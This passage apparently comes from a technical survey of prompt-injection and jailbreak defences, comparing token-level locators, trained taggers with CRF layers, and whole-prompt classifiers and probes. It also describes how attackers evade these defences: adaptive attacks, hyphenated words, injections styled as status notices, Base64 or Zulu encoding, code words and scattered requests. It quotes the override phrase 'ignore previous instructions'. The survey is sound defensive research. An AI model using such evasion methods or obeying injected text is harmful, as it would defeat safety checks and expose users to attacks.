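| Spam detection | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| AgentDojo travel | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
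| AgentDojo workplace chat | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

PISanitizer can leave the injected data behind, because its attention scores respond to instructions. On short OpenPromptInjection texts, it cut attack success from 0.75 to zero, but the score on the user's task rose only from 0.12 to 0.67, below the 0.76 measured without an attack. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to leftover data. Code is also sensitive to small deletions. With PISanitizer, the code completion score was 0.42 on clean files and between 0.35 and 0.40 after it had removed injections.

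PISanitizer did little harm to most texts without an attack. It removed an average of 0.81 tokens per clean LongBench text and left the task scores unchanged to two decimal places. It reduced performance when the text contained legitimate instructions, such as the bills in AgentDojo.

PromptLocate depends on a detector to decide which texts need treatment. In Geng and colleagues' test, DataSentinel flagged every clean long text, and PromptLocate then removed legitimate material from many of them. The score for matching a summary to the right passage fell from 1.00 to 0.27. Processing, including the model's reply, took an average of 761 seconds per text, compared with 10 seconds for PISanitizer. In PromptLocate's own test, 76-word texts took about 10 seconds on a slower graphics card.

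SONAR always removes at least one sentence from a text of two or more, even if nothing is wrong with the text. This lowered task performance on clean texts by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points across five models. Datta and colleagues consider the loss negligible for prompts with many sentences, but their clean texts averaged only 2.2 sentences, so a single deletion could remove half the material. They also deliberately excluded factual correctness from their performance measure, so it may miss the effect of deleting a fact.

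### Attackers who know the method

*PromptLocate* reports eight attacks designed against its three steps. Some insert the injection at a random position, break it up with full stops, or add words that hide the segment boundaries. Others put the data before the instruction or mix benign text into the injected data. The location score stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 and was lowest for the last two attacks. The attacker's task score was at most 0.09 after the injection was removed.

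The two attacks optimised against the detector scored only 0.24 and 0.14 before any removal, so they tested PromptLocate with weak injections. All eight tests also assume the system has already recognised the text as contaminated. An attacker who fools the detector therefore avoids localisation. Datta and colleagues report that an optimised suffix of 20 tokens got 96.5% of injected prompts past DataSentinel.

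According to Geng and colleagues, PISanitizer creates a dilemma for attackers because an instruction that a model is likely to follow should also attract its attention. They tried six adaptive attacks on HotpotQA. They wrote four by hand, including one that put ten copies of the letter X between adjacent injected tokens to keep the attention peaks apart. The other two used GCG to lower the attention on the injected text. The attacks succeeded 35% to 82% of the time without a defence, and at most 4% of the time with PISanitizer.

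The optimised attacks may be weaker than those a determined attacker could produce. They succeeded 62% of the time without a defence, compared with 96% for ordinary GCG injections, and Geng and colleagues say that the search had difficulty finding injections that the model obeyed but that received little attention. A long instruction might also evade the fixed threshold. The attention that a head distributes adds up to at most 1, so no more than 100 tokens can have an average attention above 0.01 in the same layer. An instruction of 200 tokens could stay below the threshold if attention were spread evenly over it in every layer, but it is unknown whether a model would obey such an instruction.

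To test SONAR, Datta and colleagues optimised suffixes that make an injected sentence appear not to contradict the user's instruction. Success rates stayed below 2%, which they attribute to SONAR's other scores still exposing the sentence. An attack that lowers all the scores together would be a stronger test. Datta and colleagues also alternated pieces of the injection with sentences that agree with the user's request. Fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded, but task performance fell to 0.67–0.69, compared with 0.82–0.89 under the unmodified attacks. They attribute the drop to the filler sentences, although SONAR's deletion of whole blocks may also contribute.

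### Skills, where every sentence is an instruction

Users install a skill for its instructions, so the contrast between instructions and data can't reveal a malicious command inside it. The command is adversarial because it harms the user, for example by uploading their passwords. Locate-and-Judge handles this by finding the important instructions in one step and deciding whether they are harmful in another.

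A model with half a billion parameters is prompted to read the skill and understand its operational instructions. The method scores each paragraph, bullet or code block by the attention it receives in the model's last four layers. It then passes the top five, with a little of the surrounding text, to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which judges whether they are malicious.

In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the locator ranked the injected span first in only 19%, but placed it in the top five in 86% and the top ten in 95%. Counting suspicious keywords ranked the span first more often (48%), matched the locator for the top five, and stayed at 86% for the top ten, a difference of two skills. The judge missed more skills than the locator did. It detected 11 of the 21 when given the top five spans and 10 when given every span, with no false alarms on 120 benign skills in either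 case.

Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from three public marketplaces at an estimated cost of $34. Reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. They classed 27 as false alarms and 80 as security tools with both harmful and legitimate uses, and could not agree on the other 121. The reported precision of 83% is based only on the confirmed malicious skills and the false alarms.

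Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 confirmed skills, and the same judge found 81 when given whole skills. These figures overstate recall because the 131 include only skills that at least one of the two approaches flagged. Locate-and-Judge missed 22 skills that the full reading caught, and 13 of them were one-line installers that the parser had not separated from the surrounding text. Several false alarms were skills that warn users about malware, much like the security article that quotes an attack.

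### What a latent chain would need

None of the four methods defines a joint probability distribution over labels. They mark spans by search, thresholds or ranking, so they can't give the probability that a particular token is adversarial or that a text is clean. A chain model for injections could, but it would need evidence about role in place of surprisal. If $r_i$ is a role score for token $i$, such as its attention under an order to obey everything, the log-likelihood ratio becomes

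$$\ell_i=\log\frac{p(r_i\mid c_i=1)}{p(r_i\mid c_i=0)}$$

The defender would estimate the two distributions from texts with known injections and from clean texts, including manuals, bills and security articles. This requires examples of attacks, which Hu and colleagues' uniform distribution does not. Suppose scores in a certain range occur on 9% of injected tokens and 2% of clean ones. Each token in that range then provides $\log 4.5$, or about 1.5 nats, of evidence for an injection, and an instruction of 12 such tokens provides about 18 nats.

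With Hu and colleagues' default coupling strength of 20, the penalty for two label changes is 40 nats, so the chain would miss this instruction in the middle of an email. The settings derived earlier from an attack rate of one per 100,000 tokens ($\lambda\approx7.2$ and $\mu\approx0.05$) reduce the total penalty to 15 nats, so the chain would mark the instruction. A defender could lower the penalty further at sentence boundaries, where injections are more likely to begin and end. As with surprisal, correlated errors in neighbouring scores could exaggerate the total evidence.

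Injected data needs a third label. The chain could move from ordinary text to an instruction, then to the instruction's data, and back to ordinary text. Each step would involve nine possible label pairs instead of four. The model should penalize a direct move from ordinary text to injected data but still allow it, because an attacker can put the data first. PromptLocate's inconsistency score would fit a semi-Markov model better, since it applies to a whole candidate span rather than to single tokens.

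Even with these changes, an honest bill and a fraudulent one could get the same role score. The model would need information about what the user has authorised, such as a list of known payees. Geng and colleagues suggest checking instructions found in untrusted text against security policies, or having a person confirm sensitive actions such as payments.

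## Trained token labellers and the value of neighbour links

A chain model for injected instructions would need annotated examples to learn how role scores differ between attacks and ordinary text. A defender who has such examples can also train a neural network, called a tagger, to label the tokens directly. The tagger replaces the fixed comparison between a language model and a uniform distribution with a score learned from the annotations. Each token's score can depend on all the surrounding text, so a separate link between neighbouring labels may not add anything.

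### What separate labels leave out

A typical tagger gives each token a score $z_i$ and turns it into the probability that the token is adversarial, $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$. Training raises the probability of the correct label at each position. The tagger predicts each label separately, although each prediction may use the same surrounding words.

If a tagger's probability for each token were exactly right, marking every token above 0.5 would give the fewest wrong labels on average, and links between neighbouring tokens could not improve on that. Links matter for questions about several tokens at once. Suppose the tagger can't determine whether a six-token sentence in an email addresses the assistant or the human recipient, and both are equally likely. The right probability for each token is 0.5, but all six tokens must have the same label. Tiny errors in the probabilities then decide each label,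 so the tagger may mark four tokens and leave two. Multiplying the six separate probabilities gives a 0.016 chance that the sentence is clean, when the true chance is 0.5.

### A conditional random field layer

A conditional random field (CRF) layer sits on top of the tagger and scores whole labellings:

$$\log p(c\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i c_i+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}T(c_i,c_{i+1})-\log Z(x)$$

$T$ is a table of four learned numbers, one for each pair of adjacent labels, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two labels, this is Hu and colleagues' chain with a learned score in place of the log-likelihood ratio. Apart from small corrections at the first and last token, the four numbers reduce to a coupling strength and a label bias:

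$$\lambda=\tfrac12\left[T(0,0)+T(1,1)-T(0,1)-T(1,0)\right],\qquad \mu=T(0,0)-T(1,1)$$

For example, if $T(0,0)=2$, $T(1,1)=1.5$, $T(0,1)=-3$ and $T(1,0)=-1.5$, then $\lambda=4$ and $\mu=0.5$. The Viterbi and forward-backward algorithms work as before.

Joint training raises the probability of the entire correct labelling, so the network learns scores that suit the link. Adding a chain to a tagger that has already been trained is riskier, because the chain may count the same evidence more than once. For example, the word "assistant" may be the only sign of an injection in a ten-token sentence, but a tagger that reads the whole sentence may give every token a score of 2 nats. The chain would add these up to 20 nats. Joint training can shrink the scores to correct for this, and a defender who can't retrain the tagger can at least fit a scaling factor and $\lambda$ on annotated texts.

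### Where the labels come from

Five recent systems label tokens or short segments after supervised training. None has a CRF layer, and they differ in how they obtain their labels.

*GuardNet* compares each attacked prompt with its clean original and labels every changed token as adversarial. Its attacks come from PLeak, which tries to make a model reveal its system prompt, and LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates handwritten jailbreak templates. This labelling method fits the definition of an adversarial token well, but the comparison can match a common word inside the attack with the same word in the original, leaving that word unlabelled.

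Inserting known attacks avoids that problem. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) insert instructions at random positions in 10,000 clean texts to make 100,000 contaminated ones. Khachaturov and Mullins append optimised suffixes to ordinary instructions. They label segments, roughly sentences, and count a segment as adversarial if it contains any part of the suffix.

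In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) insert short strings into 2,483 résumés. The strings exploit state-space models, which carry their memory of a text forward in a hidden state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. An order to forget everything, for example, can damage that memory even if no further instruction follows. The researchers also make a copy of each résumé with harmless phrases at the same positions, so that the detector can't succeed just by noticing an insertion.

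In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) train the basic version of their tagger without examples of attacks. They had GPT-4 mark instructions addressed to an AI in 4,000 harmless samples, on the principle that tool outputs shouldn't contain any such instructions. In manual checks of 100 samples per run, they found fewer than 5% mislabelled on average. An extended version also trains on 5,431 synthetic tool outputs containing annotated attacks. The labels differ slightly from "adversarial", because a harmless instruction to an AI is labelled 1 and a planted false claim is labelled 0.

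| System | Unit | Use of neighbours | Flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GuardNet* | token | links inside the network | replaced by a mask |
| Zhong and colleagues | token | averages the scores of five tokens | deleted |
| Das and colleagues | token | only through the network's reading of the text | deleted |
| Khachaturov and Mullins | segment | clears isolated positives | deleted, or an alarm |
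| Le Mercier and colleagues | token | none between labels | document flagged for a person to check |

Precise token labels can greatly improve a tagger. Das and colleagues trained two networks of the same kind on synthetic tool outputs built from the same collection of attacks. For one, they copied each sample's verdict onto all its tokens, and for the other they marked only the instructions. On tool outputs from AgentDojo, the token F1 was 0.65 with the copied labels and 0.95 with the marked instructions. On Agent Security Bench, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.69 and 0.68, so precise labels don't guarantee a better tagger on unfamiliar text.

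### Rare labels and distorted probabilities

Adversarial tokens are usually rare, so a tagger that labels every token ordinary can be right nearly all the time. Le Mercier and colleagues put one or two adversarial strings in a third of their files. If a string has ten tokens on average, about 0.4% of their 9.5 million tokens are adversarial. They therefore choose the probability threshold that gives the best token F1 on validation data.

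Das and colleagues instead weight errors on the rarer label more heavily during training, in inverse proportion to its frequency. *GuardNet* gives adversarial tokens a weight of 50 and uses a focal loss, which reduces the influence of tokens the network already labels well. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the focal loss multiplies that token's contribution by 0.01. Zhong and colleagues train with ordinary cross-entropy and describe no correction for label imbalance.

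Weighting helps a tagger find rare tokens, but it distorts the probabilities. If training counts each adversarial token $w$ times, the network learns odds that are $w$ times too high. With a weight of 50, a token whose true probability is 2% gets about 50%. Dividing the odds by $w$ corrects this. Focal loss also distorts the probabilities, but it needs a different correction. The distortion from weighting is worse in a chain, where a weight of 50 adds 3.9 nats to each token's evidence, or 39 nats over ten tokens.

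The imbalance in *GuardNet*'s data seems much milder than the "extreme" imbalance the paper describes. Precision, recall and accuracy together determine the share of adversarial tokens, and *GuardNet*'s published scores imply shares of 23% and 28% for the two PLeak datasets and 44% for LLM-Fuzzer. The scores for Dynamic-Attention, a rival method in the same comparison, imply only 14% to 22%. The two methods may therefore have been scored on differently split tokens, which makes the comparison less reliable.

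### Scores for tokens and for prompts

The next table gives F1 scores. The rows for Das and colleagues refer to the extended version.

| System and test | Tokens | Whole prompts or documents |
|---|---|---|
| *GuardNet*, PLeak on financial news | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| *GuardNet*, PLeak on film reviews | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| *GuardNet*, LLM-Fuzzer | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Das and colleagues, AgentDojo | 0.93 | 0.94 |
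| Das and colleagues, Agent Security Bench | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Das and colleagues, human attackers | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Le Mercier and colleagues, familiar strings | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Le Mercier and colleagues, new kinds of string | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Khachaturov and Mullins report a segment-level F1 of 0.98, which isn't comparable with a token-level score. Zhong and colleagues classify 97.9% to 99.6% of texts correctly across five language models, with false-positive rates of 0.5% to 2.4%. Zhong and colleagues' main results measure location only indirectly, through the similarity between cleaned and original texts.

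On LLM-Fuzzer, *GuardNet*'s prompt-level network makes almost no mistakes, but its token-level network has a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.91. Given the implied share of adversarial tokens, the token-level network also marks about 40% of the ordinary tokens. Masking that many would damage the user's question even if it stopped the attack. On financial news, false alarms are more common at the prompt level, where the network flags about 12% of clean prompts, while the token-level network marks about 3% of ordinary tokens.

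The scores for Das and colleagues measure agreement with GPT-4, which labelled both the training and test texts, so any systematic mistake by GPT-4 would count as correct. They also describe the basic version inconsistently, as a network with 279 million parameters in the main text and as a larger model of the same family in the appendix.

### Attacks outside the training data

A trained tagger may recognise few attacks beyond those in its training examples. The transfer tests differ greatly in difficulty.

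*GuardNet* changes the text around the attack but uses the same attack, PLeak, throughout. The network trained on film reviews reaches a token F1 of 0.90 on financial news, and the one trained on financial news reaches 0.92 on film reviews. The prompt score depends more on the training set than on the test set. The network trained on film reviews scores 0.99 on both test sets, and the one trained on financial news scores 0.95 on both. These results show transfer to new subjects, but the experiment doesn't test transfer to a new attack program.

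Khachaturov and Mullins test their filter on new suffixes from the same families of attack generators that supplied their training data. An attack counts as successful if any of up to 20 suffixes per request works. On Llama-2-7B, the filter lowers the attack success rate from 81% to 2% and from 93% to 4%. On GPT-3.5, the rate falls only from 92% to 17%, although they claim in the abstract a reduction to below 4%. In one failure, the filter deleted the gibberish but left two ordinary words, "involves grammar", which were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply.

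Zhong and colleagues trained their detector only on handwritten attack patterns and tested it on two gradient-based attacks against Llama-2-7B. GCG injections succeeded 94% to 100% of the time without the defence and 0% to 7% with it. The success rate of Neural Exec, which learns reusable attack strings, fell to zero. A version of GCG that also tried to make every token look ordinary to the detector succeeded at most 5% of the time. The method uses the model's attention to each input token while it writes its first 32 output tokens, so an attacker must hide the instruction from the detector without making the model ignore it. PISanitizer relies on a similar conflict between the attacker's goals.

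The detector did worse when the task changed. When the user asked whether two sentences meant the same thing and the attacker asked for a sentiment judgement, it missed 35% of injections on Llama-3-8B. After cleaning, 24% of the attacks still worked.

The basic version of Das and colleagues' tagger was trained without attacks, so every benchmark tests it on unfamiliar ones. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it lowered attack success from 34.7% to 5.8%. The extended version, which adds attacks to the training data, lowered it to 3.5%. The extended version did worse on BIPIA, where attack success fell from 57.1% to 26.5%, compared with 13.8% for the basic version. On InjecAgent, which uses more blatant attack phrases, attack success was 4.6% with the extended version and 29.1% with the basic one.

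Some of the improvement from the extra data comes from its resemblance to the test data. Adding 460 samples written in the style of Agent Security Bench, with the rest of the training recipe unchanged, raised token F1 on that benchmark from 0.81 to 0.96.

Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email assistant. The experts knew how the system worked and could see which words the basic tagger removed. Their attacks succeeded 34% of the time without the defence and 2.8% with it. Two methods got past the basic tagger. One broke up words with hyphens and full stops, which changed the tokens the tagger received. The extended version, trained on text with random characters inserted, caught all the attacks of this kind that had succeeded earlier. The other method presented the attacker's request as part of an automated status notice instead of a plain command, and it got past both versions.

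That second method points to a limit of any tagger that looks for instructions. *PARSE* (2026), a defence for legal, financial and other professional documents, considers attacks that imitate a document's usual language and contain no injection phrase. The paper reports no known test of instruction taggers on such attacks. It also offers the hypothesis that Das and colleagues' tagger may raise more false alarms on phrases such as the legal "shall".

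Le Mercier and colleagues test unfamiliar attacks most directly. They sort their 15 strings into three groups with different structures, train on two groups and test on the third. The average token F1 drops from 0.96 to 0.79, and the document F1 for the hardest group is 0.82. No attacker in their tests tried to evade the detector.

### What averaging neighbours adds

Zhong and colleagues come closest to testing neighbour links. Their network scores each token from the attention paid to that token alone. A mean filter then replaces each score with the average over a window of five tokens, and the method flags tokens whose average favours the adversarial label. It reports an injection if more than five flagged tokens occur in a row.

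They removed the filter on one model, Dolly-7B, and measured how many texts the detector classified correctly:

| Test | Without filter | With filter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data as in training | 97.3% | 97.9% | 0.6 |
| Similar sentences, hate speech injected | 86.5% | 93.1% | 6.6 |
| Grammar correction, inference injected | 87.8% | 96.7% | 8.9 |
| Sentiment, similar sentences injected | 86.7% | 93.9% | 7.2 |
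| Similar sentences, sentiment injected | 89.4% | 93.1% | 3.8 |
| Inference, grammar correction injected | 95.8% | 96.2% | 0.4 |

The filter adds an average of 5.4 points of accuracy on the five unfamiliar combinations, but almost nothing on familiar data. This makes sense if the network's scores become noisier away from its training data, since averaging removes some of the noise. Most of the gain comes with a window of three, and widening it further adds less. Across all six tests, average accuracy is 90.6% without the filter, 94.5% with a window of three, 95.1% with five and 95.5% with six.

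Part of the filter's gain may come from the rule that turns flagged tokens into a verdict. An injection is detected only if it produces six flagged tokens in a row, so one missed token can split a ten-token injection into two runs that are both too short. The filter fills such gaps, but a different rule, such as counting all the flagged tokens, might also have made them matter less. Zhong and colleagues don't report retuning the run length when they remove the filter. The experiment measures only verdicts, so it can't show whether the filter improves the boundaries of the spans.

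A mean filter is also a cruder link than a chain. Both turn the scores +3, +3, −4, +3, +3 into one continuous span if $\lambda$ is high enough, but they differ on a single very confident mistake, such as a token at +14 among ordinary ones at −3. Every five-token window containing that token averages +0.4, so the filter marks five tokens instead of one. That run is too short to raise an alarm, but the published algorithm still deletes the tokens if cleaning is switched on. A chain with $\lambda=8$ would require 16 nats for a span in the middle of the text, so it would mark none of the tokens.

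Khachaturov and Mullins use an even simpler rule. They relabel a flagged segment as ordinary if the segments on both sides are unflagged, because they found that real suffixes rarely appear in the middle of benign text. An attacker could exploit this by adding a harmless sentence after a one-segment suffix. The rule relies on such a sentence making the attack fail, but *Beyond Suffixes* found that the end of a prompt wasn't consistently the best position for adversarial tokens. Khachaturov and Mullins don't test the filter without the rule. *GuardNet* also doesn't test the contribution of the connections between adjacent tokens in its network, which link the tokens' features rather than their labels.

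Le Mercier and colleagues left out neighbouring tokens because they feared that their classifier would memorise the 15 strings. They blame this choice for the errors on ambiguous tokens and for part of the poor transfer. A word such as "System" can begin either an attack or a line about computer skills, and only the following words show which. Their features carry some context, since a state-space model's output at each token depends on the tokens before it, but they contain no information from later tokens.

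A chain could supply that information through its backward pass. A link with one coupling strength and one bias couldn't memorise the strings, because the words aren't part of its input. The link might also remove false alarms on isolated semicolons and the pronoun "I", which are among the classifier's most confident mistakes. But one of the 15 strings is a special end-of-text marker, which may be a single token, so a strong link could also make the model miss that attack.

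### Deleting or masking the marked tokens

The damage from a wrong label depends on what happens to the marked token. Deletion joins the words on either side, and partial deletion can leave a fragment that still works, as "involves grammar" did. *GuardNet* replaces marked tokens with a placeholder, which keeps the gap visible, but many chat models have no special mask token and would process the placeholder as ordinary text. The paper measures only whether GuardNet marks the right tokens, so it is unknown how often masking stops an attack or spoils an answer.

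Deleting an injected instruction can also leave behind the data that came with it. Zhong and colleagues compared a model's replies to cleaned texts with its replies to the originals. On their own dataset, the replies to cleaned texts won 44% to 47% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss. They won only 2% to 17% when the user wanted grammar corrected and the injection included its own sentence pair. The rate rose to around 20% when the injection had no extra sentences. The remaining loss probably occurs because grammar correction is sensitive to a single missing word.

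On clean data, Das and colleagues found no significant loss in AgentDojo performance, but the effect differed widely between models. With the basic version, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 66 of 97 tasks instead of 77, while GPT-4o completed 72 instead of 67. With so few tasks, some of this may be chance. Khachaturov and Mullins report changes from −5.1% to +0.8% on standard language tests, with the largest loss on WinoGrande, where one word can decide the answer.

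### Choosing between a tagger and a chain

The uniform chain's clearest advantage is that it needs no annotations. Das and colleagues' basic tagger comes closest among the trained systems, since it needs annotated instructions but no examples of attacks. The tagger also handles attacks written in plain English, where the uniform chain fails. For a defender without training data, the chain is the easier choice against gibberish suffixes, although no study has compared it with a trained tagger on the same prompts.

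Neither approach is reliable against new attacks. The chain detects any attack made of very improbable tokens but misses the rest. A tagger can recognise more kinds of attack, but its accuracy may fall when the format, task or wording changes. A CRF can combine both signals by scoring each token with a weighted sum of the tagger's score and the token's surprisal. High surprisal could then expose an optimised suffix that the tagger doesn't recognise.

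A CRF layer has a clearer advantage over separate labels when the goal is to estimate probabilities. Le Mercier and colleagues flag a document if any token's score passes a threshold, and in most of their tests the best threshold is above 0.98. Document length partly explains why the threshold is so high. If each ordinary token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a résumé of 1,268 tokens would trigger one 72% of the time. A CRF instead gives the probability that the whole document is clean, accounting for the tendency of neighbouring labels to agree. That probability still needs calibration for normal traffic. Wu and colleagues' gains from calibrating neighbours in machine-written text are encouraging, but much of the improvement came from position weights.

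A direct test would train the same encoder on the same data with separate labels, with a mean filter and with a CRF layer, retuning the threshold for each version. It should hold out whole attack families from training, because Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that neighbour links matter most on unfamiliar text. Token F1 alone could miss the benefit of these links, because two taggers can make the same number of token errors while one marks each injection as a single span and the other splits it into five. The test should therefore also count the fragments and run the cleaned prompts to see which attacks still work.

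## Comparison with filters that classify the whole prompt

A defender can also screen prompts without labelling individual tokens. Meta and Google have deployed filters that classify a text or conversation as a whole, and Anthropic has tested one on its production traffic. Some of these filters detect something different from what a token labeller detects, so comparing their accuracy figures requires care.

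### Safety classifiers, injection classifiers and probes

A safety classifier judges whether a text is harmful. Llama Guard, for example, is a Llama model that Meta fine-tuned to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, using a list of risks. According to *DecipherGuard* (2025), Llama Guard's original training data contained no jailbreaks, and attackers can get harmful requests past it by encoding them in Base64 or a Caesar cipher, or by translating them into Zulu.

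Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution" that describes permitted and forbidden content, then generate training examples from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Attackers later got past both by scattering a request across a longer text or having the model answer in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt.

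Their final system adds a first stage that takes little computation, checks every exchange, and sends suspicious ones to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The 2025 system had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs. The new system needs about a fortieth of the computation of an exchange classifier used alone.

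Paid testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the new system. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair of classifiers. One vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% upper limit on the new system's rate is 0.028 per thousand queries, which is above the older pair's 0.019, so these counts alone don't prove an improvement.

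An injection classifier is meant to detect attempts to take control of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, which had separate classes for jailbreaks and injected instructions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) narrows Prompt Guard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques, such as "ignore previous instructions", whether in a user's message or in outside text. A polite injected request to forward an email contains no such phrase, so it falls outside that scope.

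DataSentinel (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the detector that PromptLocate adapts, has a broader target. Its training alternates between searching for injections that evade the current detector and updating the detector to catch them.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a language model. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents one position inside the model, a linear probe computes

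$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

with learned weights $w$ and a learned constant $b$. The meaning of $p$ depends on the training labels. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on harmfulness and use it as their first stage, while other researchers train probes to recognise injections.

### Harmful content and adversarial form

A request can be harmful without containing any adversarial tokens, and an attacker can add adversarial tokens to a harmless request:

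| Prompt | Harmful request? | Adversarial tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question about breaking into a car | yes | no |
| The same question with an optimised suffix | yes | yes |
| Question about baking bread with an optimised suffix | no | yes |
| Email with an injected order to name the longest river | no | yes |
| Plain question about baking bread | no | no |

Whether a safety classifier or a suffix detector has higher accuracy can depend on the mix of test prompts and on whether the labels record harm or suffixes. On a test set of 100 harmful requests with suffixes and 100 harmless requests without them, a perfect version of either would score 100%. If the test set also included 100 harmful requests without suffixes and 100 harmless requests with them, the suffix detector's accuracy would fall to 50% when the labels record harm, although it would still find every suffix. The safety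 classifier's accuracy would fall to 50% instead if the labels recorded suffixes.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent benchmark of 33 systems, shows this effect in real filters. Its labels count a harmless request as benign even when it is wrapped in a jailbreak. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts in the jailbreak tests. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for general language models asked whether a prompt was harmful. Many of the dedicated detectors' false positives would be correct if the task were to detect added jailbreaks.

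The ranking reverses on prompt injection. PIGuard, a small injection classifier, caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of benign prompts, while no general model caught more than 69.2% of injections. But the general models were asked the same question about harm, and many injections don't involve harm. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that asking specifically about injection might narrow the gap.

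On plain harmful requests, Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4% with a false-positive rate of 2.0%, and the best system, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, caught 94.9% with no false positives on 300 benign prompts. A surprisal-based token labeller should flag almost none of these harmful requests. BELLS-O doesn't measure how well a filter detects suffixes optimised against a particular model, since it includes only generic imitations of them.

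### Llama Guard behind a change-point gate

Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared Llama Guard with their change-point detector on a stream of 17,297 prompts. The stream contained 724 harmful requests with optimised suffixes and 16,573 benign prompts, which they sampled to have perplexities around three times those of fluent attacks.

They then sent a prompt to Llama Guard only if its change-point score reached a threshold, and flagged it only if Llama Guard also classified it as unsafe.

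| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | – |
| Llama Guard 1 with gate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 with gate | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |

The savings depend on how the researchers picked the threshold. They rounded F1 to two decimals, kept all the thresholds that tied for the best rounded value, and reported the one that saved the most calls. At the threshold with the highest unrounded F1, the gate saved only 22.3% of calls to Llama Guard 1 and 16.7% of calls to Llama Guard 2. F1 doesn't count benign prompts that the system correctly lets through, so the gate can send very different numbers of them to the guard at thresholds with nearly the same F1.

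Llama Guard 1 took 0.55 seconds per prompt on an H100 graphics card, so the larger saving cuts the average by 0.23 seconds and the smaller one by 0.12. However, the gate with the larger saving misses about 22 attacks that Llama Guard 1 would have caught. The thresholds were chosen on the same stream used to measure the savings, so results on new traffic could differ. Under the same selection rule, the best windowed perplexity gates saved 18.2% and 13.5%, though the high perplexity of the benign prompts put these gates at a disadvantage.

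The stream contains no plain harmful requests, which a real safety filter would have to catch. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that harmful and harmless requests have similar entropies, so the gate would probably let many plain harmful requests skip Llama Guard. The experiment can't measure how often this would happen. A company using this gate would depend more on the protected model to refuse such requests.

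The gate also can't catch attacks that Llama Guard misses, because Llama Guard and the change-point detector must both flag a prompt. To catch any of these attacks, including suffixes optimised to evade Llama Guard, the system would have to act on a change-point alarm alone, which would bring back that detector's high false-positive rate.

### Probes that read one position

Many probes read only the last token of a prompt, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained such probes on plain harmful and benign prompts, then tested them on held-out harmful requests placed inside jailbreak templates. The table also gives false-positive rates on XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The last two columns show results for a method that follows the whole prompt.

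| Model | Plain harmful caught | Jailbreaks caught | XSTest flagged | Jailbreaks caught, whole prompt | XSTest flagged, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

For 279 missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original request inside the template. In every case, the probe gave an unsafe score at the request, but the score had dropped by the last token. Flagging a prompt if any position scored high caught all the jailbreaks, but it also flagged all the XSTest prompts. A high score somewhere in a prompt is therefore weak evidence of harm, and the 279 cases don't by themselves show that the probe recognised the requests.

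The method in the last two columns is based on how the hidden states change from token to token. Doda reduces each hidden state to 64 numbers and fits one two-state hidden Markov model to harmful prompts and another to benign ones. A prompt's score is the log-likelihood ratio of the harmful-prompt model to the benign-prompt model, divided by the number of tokens.

This score detected 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed. The two hidden states don't stand for ordinary and adversarial tokens, as the labels in Hu and colleagues' chain do, so the method classifies prompts without locating an attack. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector. The evaluation lacks harmless requests in the same templates, so it is unclear how much the method responds to the template rather than the request. The results support reading every position for token-level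 detection, but only with a rule that combines the scores.

Typos also weaken probes that read a single position. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, presented at ICML in 2026) reports that a typo changes the direction of the hidden state at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees. The effect falls below 15% within about ten tokens. With about three typos per message, the detection rate of a single-position injection probe fell by 12.0 percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate.

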